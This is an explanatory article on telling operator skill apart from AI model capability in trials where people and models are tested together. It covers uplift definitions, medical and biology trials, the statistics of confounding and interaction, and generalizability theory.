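# Telling operator skill from AI capability when people and AI are tested together

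## What a combined human-and-AI score measures

Many tests of artificial intelligence score a person and an AI model working together. For example, a doctor might diagnose cases with access to a chatbot, a programmer might repair software with a coding assistant, or someone with no laboratory training might try to grow cells with advice from a language model. The score depends on how good the person is at the task, what the model can contribute, and how well the person uses the model. A single score cannot show how much each of these mattered. Researchers in medicine, biosecurity and software engineering have all faced this problem, and their attempts to solve it differ widely in what they can establish.

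The difficulty is easiest to see when the AI makes no visible difference. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt procedures that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with the models, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

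Anyone acting on such a result needs to know why the models did not help. If they lacked the knowledge, even a skilled user would have got little out of them for this task. A safety team could then reasonably leave its restrictions as they are and repeat the test when a more capable model appears. A developer who wanted the model to be useful in a laboratory would have to improve the model itself.

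Perhaps the model had the knowledge but the participants could not draw it out, because they asked vague questions, left out details or stopped at the first reply. A hospital or firm that got this result would have a reason to train its staff, or to buy an interface that prompts users for the details they forget. The same result is bad news for someone worried about misuse, because practice or good instructions from somebody else could remove the obstacle without any change to the model.

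The models may also have given good answers that the participants did not act on. Participants may have distrusted the advice, failed to tell it from bad advice that came with it, or lacked the manual skill to carry it out. Adding knowledge to the model would then change little. The remedy would be to change how the model supports its answers, teach people to judge them, or give the person less say over the final decision, though this last option carries its own risks.

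These explanations can all be true at once. Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and that participants had trouble getting accurate output from them for the task. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core procedures, so chance could easily have hidden a real difference between the groups.

Researchers can tell the explanations apart if they measure at more than one point. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with written medical scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The same models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of their conversations with members of the public, and those people included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The drop between the conversation and the final answer was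 larger than the drop between the models working alone and the conversation. Gaps in the models' medical knowledge explain very little of the overall decline.

### Terms

Researchers use several of the words in this field loosely, and much of the confusion over results starts there. The following meanings keep the parts separate:

- Operator: the person who uses the AI model in the test.
- Domain skill: how well the operator does the task without AI.
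- AI-use skill: how well the operator gets help from a model and judges what it produces. Domain skill and AI-use skill together make up operator proficiency.
- Model capability: what the model can contribute to a task under a stated way of using it.
- Elicitation: the prompting, tools and set-up that someone uses to draw out what a model can do.
- Combined score: the result of an operator and a model working together.
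- Model-alone score: the model's result with no study participant involved, under the evaluator's own elicitation.
- Uplift: the combined score minus the score of comparable people without the model. Some studies report a ratio instead.
- Interaction: the part of a combined score that depends on which operator works with which model.
- Randomised controlled trial: a study that assigns participants to conditions by chance, so that the groups are alike on average before the test and a reliable difference afterwards is an effect of the condition.

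Domain skill and AI-use skill overlap in practice. An experienced virologist will spot a wrong answer about viruses without being especially good at using chatbots. Model capability is defined only for a stated set-up, because the same model may do far better with search tools and a careful prompt than in a bare chat window. In a trial, the operator does much of the elicitation, so a low combined score from inexperienced operators partly measures the model under poor elicitation. This is the main reason the person's contribution and the model's are so hard to separate.

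Suppose people score 40 out of 100 on their own and comparable people score 55 with a model. The uplift is 15 points, or a ratio of about 1.4. That gain could come from unskilled operators using a strong model or skilled operators using a middling one.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "human uplift study" for trials that measure how much access to AI changes people's performance compared with what it would have been otherwise. They concede that the name is misleading, because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents wider disagreement. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has linked uplift studies to how bad actors might use AI to cause real-world harm. OpenAI has sometimes used the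 word for a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison.

The size of an uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, researchers often compare people with AI tools to people with basic internet access. Search engines now build AI into their results, so the comparison group may be getting some AI help too. Finding no uplift over that group is therefore weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than finding none over people with a textbook.

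### Three questions

A trial of people working with AI can measure how well a given group does with a given model today, what the model could do for a skilled operator, or how good the people themselves are. Different institutions care about each of these. People often want a single trial to settle all three, but a trial suited to one will usually measure the others poorly.

Deployers want to know how well their own users will do with the AI. A hospital considering a diagnostic chatbot for its junior doctors can test a sample of them with it and use the combined score. It doesn't need to separate the doctors' skill from the chatbot's capability unless the score is disappointing and it has to decide whether to replace the software or train the staff. The most important conditions are that the participants resemble the eventual users and that the trial uses the same software the hospital will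 deploy.

Safety evaluators, who work at AI companies and government institutes and judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm, need to know what the model could do for an operator who is good at using it, or who will become good. Testing ordinary novices in their first weeks will tend to underestimate this. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after several years of practice. Even a study that finds a large uplift can leave it unclear how well people would do with that practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that need no laboratory. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices they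 were assisting, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models on those tasks.

Employers and examiners want to assess the person, but a weak candidate with a strong model can get the same combined score as a strong candidate with a weak model. If every candidate uses the same model under the same rules, differences between their scores provide some information about operator proficiency with that model, though they still mix domain skill with skill at using AI. A rise in someone's score after they get access to AI also doesn't prove that they have learned anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes a related point about trials with poorly chosen outcome measures, where scores may rise with AI without providing credible evidence that human capability in the domain has improved.

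The deployer should recruit typical users, and the safety evaluator should recruit or train unusually capable ones. The examiner should hold the model fixed and vary the people. The deployer can use a trial of untrained novices with current chatbots to answer questions about novices. Without further evidence, nobody should quote its result as a limit on what the model could do or as a measure of the participants' skill.

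### The case for testing pairs

An evaluator can't always avoid these problems by testing the model alone. A chatbot can't physically handle cells, for example, so it can't be scored alone on keeping them alive in a dish. Where a model-alone score does exist, it leaves out the person who chooses the question, supplies the facts and decides what to do with the answer.

There is no standard correction for that omission either. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe tests for misuse, such as help with designing a biological weapon, as essentially tests of a human–AI team, and they claim that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the models' solo results instead greatly overstated what members of the public achieved with them. A person may supply abilities that the model lacks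 or lose information that the model would have used well, and which effect is larger depends on the task and the person.

Model-alone scores may not even rank models correctly as assistants. *CentaurBench* compares how well models do seven kinds of work task with how well they advise a weaker model doing the same work. The two rankings agreed only modestly, and the best model at doing the work lost as an adviser on five of the seven tasks. The worker being advised was a standardised piece of software, so the result is at most suggestive for human operators, but it undercuts the assumption that the model with the best solo score will be the best assistant.

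Kulveit and colleagues have a broader argument, about where evaluation leads the industry. Machine-learning researchers by convention treat a problem as solved when a system working by itself beats a human baseline. Developers work towards the tests that the field rewards. If those tests reward replacing people, the argument goes, developers will build substitutes for human labour, with lower wages and wider inequality as possible results, and will neglect abilities that matter to a partner: asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the user's expertise, helping the user learn. I̶t̶

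 is the step from benchmarks to wages that rests on the least evidence here, since Kulveit and colleagues cite economic theory for it and do not measure how far a change of benchmark changes what firms build. The case for testing pairs does not depend on that step. A buyer who wants an assistant has reason to test it as an assistant whatever happens to wages.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep model-alone tests, which they think measure something different. They propose three tiers: model-alone benchmarks for cheap screening, stand-ins for human users while developers refine a design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. For a first benchmark, they suggest using real software problems from public code repositories under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. They would also test participants without AI before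 and after the assisted session, which would give an examiner some of the evidence about learning that a combined score lacks.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, had made a similar proposal a year earlier under the name "centaur evaluation", after the creature that is half human and half horse. The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, sets out what such a test must specify: who the humans are and what training they may have, what the human and the model can each see and do, and how the evaluator scores the outcome. It then expresses the result as a production function, the device economists use to relate a firm's output to its inputs:

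Y = fᵢ(K, L)

In Y = fᵢ(K, L), Y is the team's performance, K is the budget of computation or text that the model may use, L is the number of minutes of human time, and i identifies the model. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, fᵢ(0, L), and setting L to zero gives the model's, fᵢ(K, 0). Comparing the joint score with fᵢ(0, L) shows how much the person gains from the AI, and comparing it with fᵢ(K, 0) shows how much the AI gains from the person. An evaluator can also measure how much performance rises with one more minute of human time, ∂fᵢ/∂L, which is useful when that time is scarce, as a surgeon's is.

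The notation is helpful, but it has no term for operator skill. L counts minutes, so an hour from a novice counts the same as an hour from an expert. The function is indexed by model but not by person, so it describes a model together with whichever pool of people the evaluator recruited. The design also allows competitors to bring their own humans, so a high place on such a leaderboard could reflect good recruiting as much as a good model. Differences in how people work with a model do seem to matter. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark with human-only, AI-only and joint settings, experts who studied the logs found that high performers reasoned actively with the AI to find better solutions. This way of working may raise scores, or good programmers may be the ones who work this way.

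Kulveit and colleagues call participants' skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable, meaning one that can distort a comparison because it affects the result and may differ between groups. They say their whole programme depends on measuring it. They also respond to the complaint that human variability makes results hard to reproduce, pointing to established methods: testing the same people under several conditions, recruiting enough participants, and reporting who they were.

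Those methods make a combined score more trustworthy for the people in the study, but they help less in applying it elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of users, task, setting and AI system. That is not a serious restriction for a hospital that tests its own doctors with its own chatbot, provided it acts soon and the supplier does not change the model. The result is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know about practised users two years from now, because both the operators and the models will have changed. Repeating the trial requires new participants, whereas a fixed set of exam questions can be given to a new model the same day. To apply the old result to more skilled users, the regulator would need to know how the combined score rises with AI-use skill,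 and two group averages don't show that.

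## The statistics: what can be separated and what cannot

A simple equation shows what a group average leaves out. Write the combined score of operator i working with model j on task t as:

Xᵢⱼₜ = μ + Oᵢ + Mⱼ + Tₜ + (OM)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ

μ is the average over all the operators, models and tasks, and every other term is a departure from that average. Oᵢ is how far operator i's results lie above or below μ whichever model they use, so it reflects operator proficiency. Mⱼ is how far results with model j lie above or below μ, averaged over the operators. Tₜ is positive for an easy task and negative for a hard one. (OM)ᵢⱼ is the interaction, the amount by which operator i does better or worse with model j than we would expect from Oᵢ and Mⱼ alone. A programmer who has used one assistant every day for a year may well have a positive interaction with it. The noise term, eᵢⱼₜ, covers everything else, including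 luck, fatigue, randomness in the model's replies, marking errors, and any tendency of an operator or a model to do well on some tasks and badly on others.

Mⱼ is an average over a particular set of operators, so it is not quite the same as model capability. If there is any interaction between operator and model, Mⱼ will change when the operators do.

Experimenters create some of the noise. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. Participants who don't know how they will be scored guess at different goals, and researchers can't separate the resulting variation from real differences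 in how people do the task.

### Two sound trials and a wrong ranking

Suppose that skilled and unskilled operators would get these average scores on the same set of tasks:

| | Without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 45 | 70 | 75 |
| Unskilled operators | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Model B scores 5 points higher than model A with skilled operators and 10 points higher with unskilled ones. But if one team tests only A, with skilled operators, and another tests only B, with unskilled operators, the published scores would be 70 for A and 60 for B, and A would look better by 10 points.

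Averaged over the two models, skilled operators score 17.5 points higher than unskilled ones (72.5 against 55). Averaged over the two groups of operators, B scores 7.5 points higher than A (67.5 against 60). The published comparison attributes the skilled operators' whole advantage to A, so A misleadingly appears to lead B by 10 points (17.5 minus 7.5).

Even if each team had included a control group, A could still look better. Suppose the skilled control group scores 45 and the unskilled control group scores 40. The uplift is then 25 points with A and 20 with B. Reporting ratios doesn't help either, since A multiplies its operators' scores by 1.56 and B by 1.5.

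To see why the control groups fail, treat working without AI as one more condition and label it 0. With task and noise averaged out, the uplift is:

Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢ₀ = (Mⱼ − M₀) + [(OM)ᵢⱼ − (OM)ᵢ₀]

Subtracting the control scores cancels the operator term Oᵢ but leaves the part in square brackets, which is the extra benefit these operators get from this model compared with what operators get from it on average. In the example, skilled people gain 27.5 points from a model on average and unskilled people gain 15. The subtraction therefore removes only 5 of the 17.5 points of operator advantage, and the remaining 12.5 are still more than B's lead of 7.5. Two groups could even have identical scores without AI and differ only in AI-use skill, in which case subtracting the control scores would correct nothing.

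### Where the error enters

Within each trial, random assignment balances AI-use skill and everything else on average. The 25 points are therefore a sound estimate of what A adds for the skilled people in one trial, and the 20 points of what B adds for the unskilled people in the other. Chance can still leave the groups in a trial unbalanced, as *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* points out, though the imbalance tends to shrink as the groups grow.

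Within each trial, operator proficiency is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes how large the effect of the AI is. It becomes a confounder when somebody compares the 25 with the 20 and attributes the difference to the models. Nobody randomised participants between the two trials. Everyone who used A was skilled and everyone who used B was unskilled, so no analysis of those two trials alone can separate the difference between the models from the difference between the people. Kulveit and colleagues call AI-use skill a confounding variable, which is right for comparisons of this kind, but "effect modifier" is more exact for a single randomised trial.

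A single trial can mislead in the same way if a reader takes "A adds 25 points" to be a fact about A alone, because A adds only 10 points for unskilled people. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs*, which concerns medical trials, states that a trial's effect will differ in another population if some characteristic modifies the effect and is distributed differently there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* guards against this mistake with a template for claims in which the researcher names the population, the task, the form of AI access, the comparison group and the study period.

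Medical statisticians often face this problem when they compare two drugs that nobody has tested against each other. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* sets out the logic. The advantage of B over A in any one population is the effect of B minus the effect of A in that population. In the example this gives 30 − 25 = 5 for skilled operators and 20 − 10 = 10 for unskilled ones. The standard method takes the two effects from different trials and assumes that each would be the same in both populations. Here it subtracts the effect of A in skilled operators from the effect of B in unskilled ones, which gives 20 − 25 = −5 and so has the wrong sign.

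Control groups make the comparison less demanding. *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal* distinguishes variables that affect the outcome from variables that alter the effect of treatment. To compare the raw scores of 70 and 60 fairly, the two groups of operators would have to match on both kinds. To compare the uplifts of 25 and 20, they need to match only on variables that alter the gain. But AI-use skill does alter the gain, and an evaluator who wanted to adjust for it would need both teams to have measured it in the same way. The two groups would also have to overlap in skill, and the trial of A included no unskilled people to whom a statistician could give extra weight.

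Whether proficiency counts as an effect modifier also depends on the scale. A model that takes one group from 20 to 30 and another from 40 to 60 multiplies both scores by 1.5, but adds 10 points to one and 20 to the other. Someone who reports that a model "helps everyone equally" has to say whether they mean points or ratios.

### What each added comparison identifies

Evaluators can escape the trap by collecting more kinds of score. Each addition settles something different:

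| Added comparison | What it identifies | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | Domain skill and, by subtraction, the uplift for people like these | The model's contribution and the people's AI-use skill |
| The model alone | What the model achieves under the evaluator's elicitation | How much of that a given operator would draw out and use |
| Several models for each person | Differences between those models for those people | The model's general advantage and its fit with those people |
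| Several people for each model | How widely results vary among users of that model | General proficiency and fit with that one model |
| Repeated trials for each pair | The size of the noise and, if the people and models are crossed, the interaction | Operator-by-task and model-by-task effects, unless the tasks are crossed too |

The scores of the person alone and the AI alone only partly predict their combined score. *ChatBench* (2025), a study in which people answered benchmark questions with a chatbot, used a linear model to predict the accuracy of people with the AI on each question from the accuracy of people alone and of the AI alone. The predictions correlated with the real results at 0.55 when participants answered first and then consulted the AI, and at 0.63 when they went directly to it, so they explained roughly 30% and 40% of the variation between questions. Some of the unexplained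 variation is presumably noise in the accuracy figures, but the solo scores are still a poor substitute for testing the pair. They are still needed as baselines. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on human–AI collaboration, compares each pair with the better of the human alone and the AI alone in the same experiment.

The most direct way to solve the A and B problem is to have each person use both models. Subtracting one of a person's scores from the other removes Oᵢ, and in the example it gives the correct answers of 5 and 10. But people learn as they go, so researchers have to vary the order of the models and use fresh tasks. They can avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning each person in a single pool to A or B, which identifies the average difference between the models for that pool. A cheaper method is to take the inputs that people wrote for one model and run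 them on another, which splits the difference between two models into a part due to the model and a part due to changes in what people type.

Pooling many trials that each tested one model on one group does not by itself show whether the people, the tasks or the AI systems made the effects vary. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* differed in all three and in their designs, so the analysis allows the true effect to vary from one experiment to the next and estimates how much it varies.

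### Interaction and noise

Suppose every operator uses every model once, on one task. An analyst can average each operator's scores to estimate Oᵢ and each model's scores to estimate Mⱼ. The leftover for each operator-model pair is the gap between its actual score and the score these averages predict. If an operator beats the prediction by 6 points with model A, the operator and model may suit each other, or the operator may have had a good day. The leftover is (OM)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₜ, and the analyst can't separate the two terms with only one score per pair.

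More data won't separate the highest-order interaction from pure error if each combination of conditions still has only one score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, combined 300 writers, 2 tasks, 6 text encoders and 4 scoring components in every possible way, which produced 14,400 scores. Because each combination had only one score, the analysis still had to treat the interaction and the error as a single residual.

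Repeated trials separate the interaction from noise. If each pair completes n comparable trials, the scatter of scores within a pair gives the noise variance, σ²(e). The leftovers calculated from the pairs' averages have a variance of about σ²(OM) + σ²(e)/n, so subtracting σ²(e)/n leaves the interaction variance, σ²(OM). With a noise variance of 64, four trials per pair and leftovers with a variance of 25, the interaction variance would be 25 − 64/4 = 9, so the fit between person and model would typically move a score by about 3 points.

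Researchers can easily rerun software on the same task. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' reasoning results are, attributes only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models to repeat runs themselves, though it leaves more than a quarter unexplained. Repeating a trial with a human operator is harder because the operator remembers the answer, so researchers have to substitute a new task of the same kind. The apparent noise between trials then includes the operator's strengths on particular tasks.

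A trial can measure the interaction between a model and a skill group without testing anyone twice, provided there are several people in each group, but measuring it precisely takes many people. Suppose each of the four combinations of skill group and model contains n people whose scores have a standard deviation of s. The average advantage of B over A has a standard error of s/√n. The difference between B's advantage for unskilled people and its advantage for skilled people has a standard error of 2s/√n. Halving a standard error takes four times the sample, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing an interaction requires about four times as many participants as testing a main effect. That figure assumes the two effects are equally large. In the A and B example, the interaction is 5 points and the average difference between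 the models is 7.5, so detecting the interaction equally well would take nine times as many people.

### People and tasks as samples

An evaluator usually wants to draw conclusions about more people and tasks than the ones in the study. The analysis therefore has to allow for the fact that a different sample of either would have given a different result.

Treating scores from the same person as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose ten people use model A, ten others use model B, and everyone completes the same 100 tasks, giving 1,000 scores for each model. Suppose also that people's true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each person's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points around their own average. An analyst who treats all the scores as independent will calculate a standard error of 1 point for the difference between the models. The correct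 figure is about 4.6, because only ten people used each model. A 3-point lead for B would look convincing with the smaller standard error, but it could easily be due to chance differences between the two groups of people. Giving everyone 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would lower the correct standard error only to about 4.5.

The same reasoning applies to tasks. Testing a thousand people on one software repair provides good evidence about that repair but little about programming in general. If both models are tested on the same tasks, the difficulty a task poses for everyone cancels out of the comparison, but any advantage it happens to give model A does not.

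Statisticians handle this with mixed-effects models, which estimate an average effect while letting each person and task differ from it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives each participant, question and dataset its own baseline. A separate baseline for each person captures Oᵢ, but not differences in how much people gain from the AI. To capture those, the analyst has to let the AI's effect vary between people, and the study has to collect enough data to estimate that variation.

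None of this makes volunteers a representative sample. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that random sampling is often not feasible in clinical trials, so their participants are not representative of patients in general. An AI trial that recruits students has the same limitation. Its standard error reflects the chance variation from recruiting these students rather than similar ones, but not how the results would differ for working virologists.

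A hospital choosing between models A and B can treat them as fixed, because it only wants to know about those two products. Someone making a claim about language models in general has to treat the tested models as a sample, and that sample is usually very small.

### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has had a systematic method for such problems for half a century. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, or G theory, because a pupil's essay mark depends on the question and the marker as well as on the pupil. The older theory of test scores divided a mark into a true score and a single error term. G theory divides the variance of scores by source, so an examiner can see which source adds the most error.

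Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) works through an invented writing test in which every person answers every question and every rater marks every answer. This initial experiment, called a G study, yields a variance for each source:

| Source of variance | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 |
| Question | 0.06 |
| Rater | 0.02 |
| Person by question | 0.15 |
| Person by rater | 0.04 |
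| Question by rater | 0.00 |
| Residual | 0.12 |

The 0.15 means that people rank differently on different questions, and it is almost four times the figure for raters. The examiner can then run a decision study (D study) in G theory to calculate how a particular test would perform. Averaging over several questions or raters divides the matching variance by their number. With three questions and two raters, the error that affects people's ranking is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/(3 × 2) = 0.09. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. If the examiner wants to know whether someone passes a fixed mark, the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the raters matter too, so the error rises to 0.12 and the corresponding coefficient falls to 0.68.

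The method carries over to people working with AI once the evaluator decides what is under measurement. If the aim is to rank models, and the same operators use every model on the same tasks, the coefficient is:

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(OM)/n₁ + σ²(MT)/n₂ + σ²(e)/(n₁n₂)]

Here n₁ is the number of operators, n₂ is the number of tasks, and σ²(MT) is the model-by-task interaction, now separated from the noise. General operator proficiency does not appear, because it raises or lowers every model's score equally. If each model has its own operators, σ²(O)/n₁ is added to the error, which is the A and B problem in another form. It is also added if a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model crosses a fixed danger threshold, since a weak set of operators will lower every model's score. Only adding operators can reduce σ²(OM)/n₁, no matter how many tasks are used.

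Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found this pattern in tests with no human operator. They studied AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The scaffold's role is roughly that of the operator in a human trial. Across nine benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete model–scaffold systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model coefficients by at most 0.097. How well a model and a scaffold work together matters to someone buying the combination, but it is a source of error when ranking models. Similarly, the interaction between doctors and a chatbot is part of what a hospital wants to measure, but it is a nuisance to anyone who wants to rank chatbots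 for all users.

An examiner who wants to rank people has another problem if everyone uses the same model. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls it "the problem of one". A test with a single essay question can't separate a person's writing ability from their affinity for that question, so the affinity counts as ability and the test looks more reliable than it is. For the invented writing test, with one question and two raters, his formulas give an apparent coefficient of 0.83 when the real one is 0.52. A test with a single AI model likewise can't separate general proficiency from a knack for that model. Repeating the test with more people doesn't solve the problem, and neither does averaging several tests that each used a different model on different people. Brennan's remedy is a side study, possibly with fewer people, in which the same people are tested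 with at least two versions of whatever the main test held constant.

Such side studies can't give precise estimates if they are very small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied G theory to safety scores for five models, each tested with four scaffolds on four benchmarks. The coefficient for ranking the models was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, and dropping one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. Five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. Five operators would likewise be too few to estimate precisely how much operators differ, however many tasks each completed.

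## Trials that test the person, the model and the pair

The easiest way to separate the person's contribution to a combined score from the model's is to also score people without the model and the model without people on the same tasks. Researchers normally assign participants at random to work with or without the model, and then they themselves give the model the tasks.

### What the order of the scores suggests

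| Order, best first | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Pair, then person and model in either order | The person and the model are good at different things, and the person can often tell which of them is right |
| Model, pair, person | The model helps, but operators fail to draw out or use part of what it can do |
| Person, pair, model | Operators take bad advice from a model that is weaker than they are |
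| Person and model in either order, then pair | Working together costs more than it brings, perhaps because it takes time or spreads errors |

If the pair scores the same as the person and well below the model, the operators either got little from the model or ignored it. If the pair scores the same as the model and well above the person, the operators may have just passed on the model's answers.

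In practice, the pair often does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from many fields, as summarised in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two working alone.

Average scores for the person, the model and the pair can hide how the person uses the model's advice. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, a model gets 80 right, and at least one of them is right in 90. A doctor who accepts everything the model suggests will score 80, and so will a doctor who adopts 25 of the 30 correct answers that only the model had and keeps 5 of the 10 that only the doctor had. To tell these doctors apart, a researcher has to record each doctor's answer to each case before and after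 they see the model's advice.

### Members of the public with chatbots

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues is a clear example of the design, and its results rank differently on each of its two questions. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name all the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, had listed the conditions that fit the symptoms.

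The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them meant a search engine or a trusted health website. The "person alone" in this trial therefore had access to the internet. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to each model and collected 600 answers from it directly.

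| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Bean and colleagues describe both results in their abstract as no better than the control group's. That understates the gap in naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). On that task, the model alone did best, followed by the control group and then the participants with a chatbot.

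The chatbot users and the control group did not differ reliably in choosing the level of care. The models alone averaged 56.3%, much better than the 20% expected from guessing but hardly expert. Llama 3 alone did not score reliably higher than its users. The idea that users held back a capable model therefore fits the results for naming conditions much better than those for choosing the level of care, where the models themselves were often wrong.

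The ranking of the three models also changed between the stages. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. The solo scores did not predict the ranking in conversation, but the differences between models at that stage are within the margin of error, so that ranking may be due to chance.

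### Where the answers were lost

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

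The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

It isn't always clear whether the person or the model made the mistake. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, which it is, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. The first participant left out that important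 fact and the model's reassuring reply didn't include a question about it, so an analyst could reasonably attribute the failure to either.

Participants also dropped answers that the model had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little. About two in three suggestions were wrong, so participants weren't simply ignoring good advice. They were right to drop some suggestions but couldn't tell which ones to drop.

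The scoring rule may also account for some of the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants usually gave one condition. A model asked for all the relevant conditions can easily give several, which improves its chances of a match even if it understands the case no better.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models' accuracy on 236 related questions from medical licensing exams was largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%. The team also replaced the participants with simulated users. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for a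 total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. Their results were also far too uniform. For the level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario were either right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. When choosing care, people found the scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients only slightly easier than the others. The two groups' scores for naming conditions showed no relationship.

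The models scored 94.9% when they read the scenario directly and 60.7% when another model played the patient, described the scenario to them and gave the final answer. The score fell by about 34 points with no human in the test. This isn't a clean measure of the effect of conversation, because the simulated patient had instructions to use simple language, keep its messages short and act ignorant. But it does suggest that some of the loss comes from turning a complete written case into a chat, whether a person or a model plays the patient.

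### Newer models and real symptoms

Participants used these models in late summer and autumn 2024. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that current models are significantly better at health questions and that the company has retired the one used in the trial. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author of the trial counters that studies of newer versions for patient triage suggest the same problems remain. Both could be right, since a model can get better at answering questions while its users still leave out information. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages and over time.

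A much larger trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested one remedy, though with a model that is no longer new. It randomised 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. Participants described their own symptoms rather than working from written cases. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four kept asking questions, either from a standard medical list or chosen by the model, before giving a final diagnosis.

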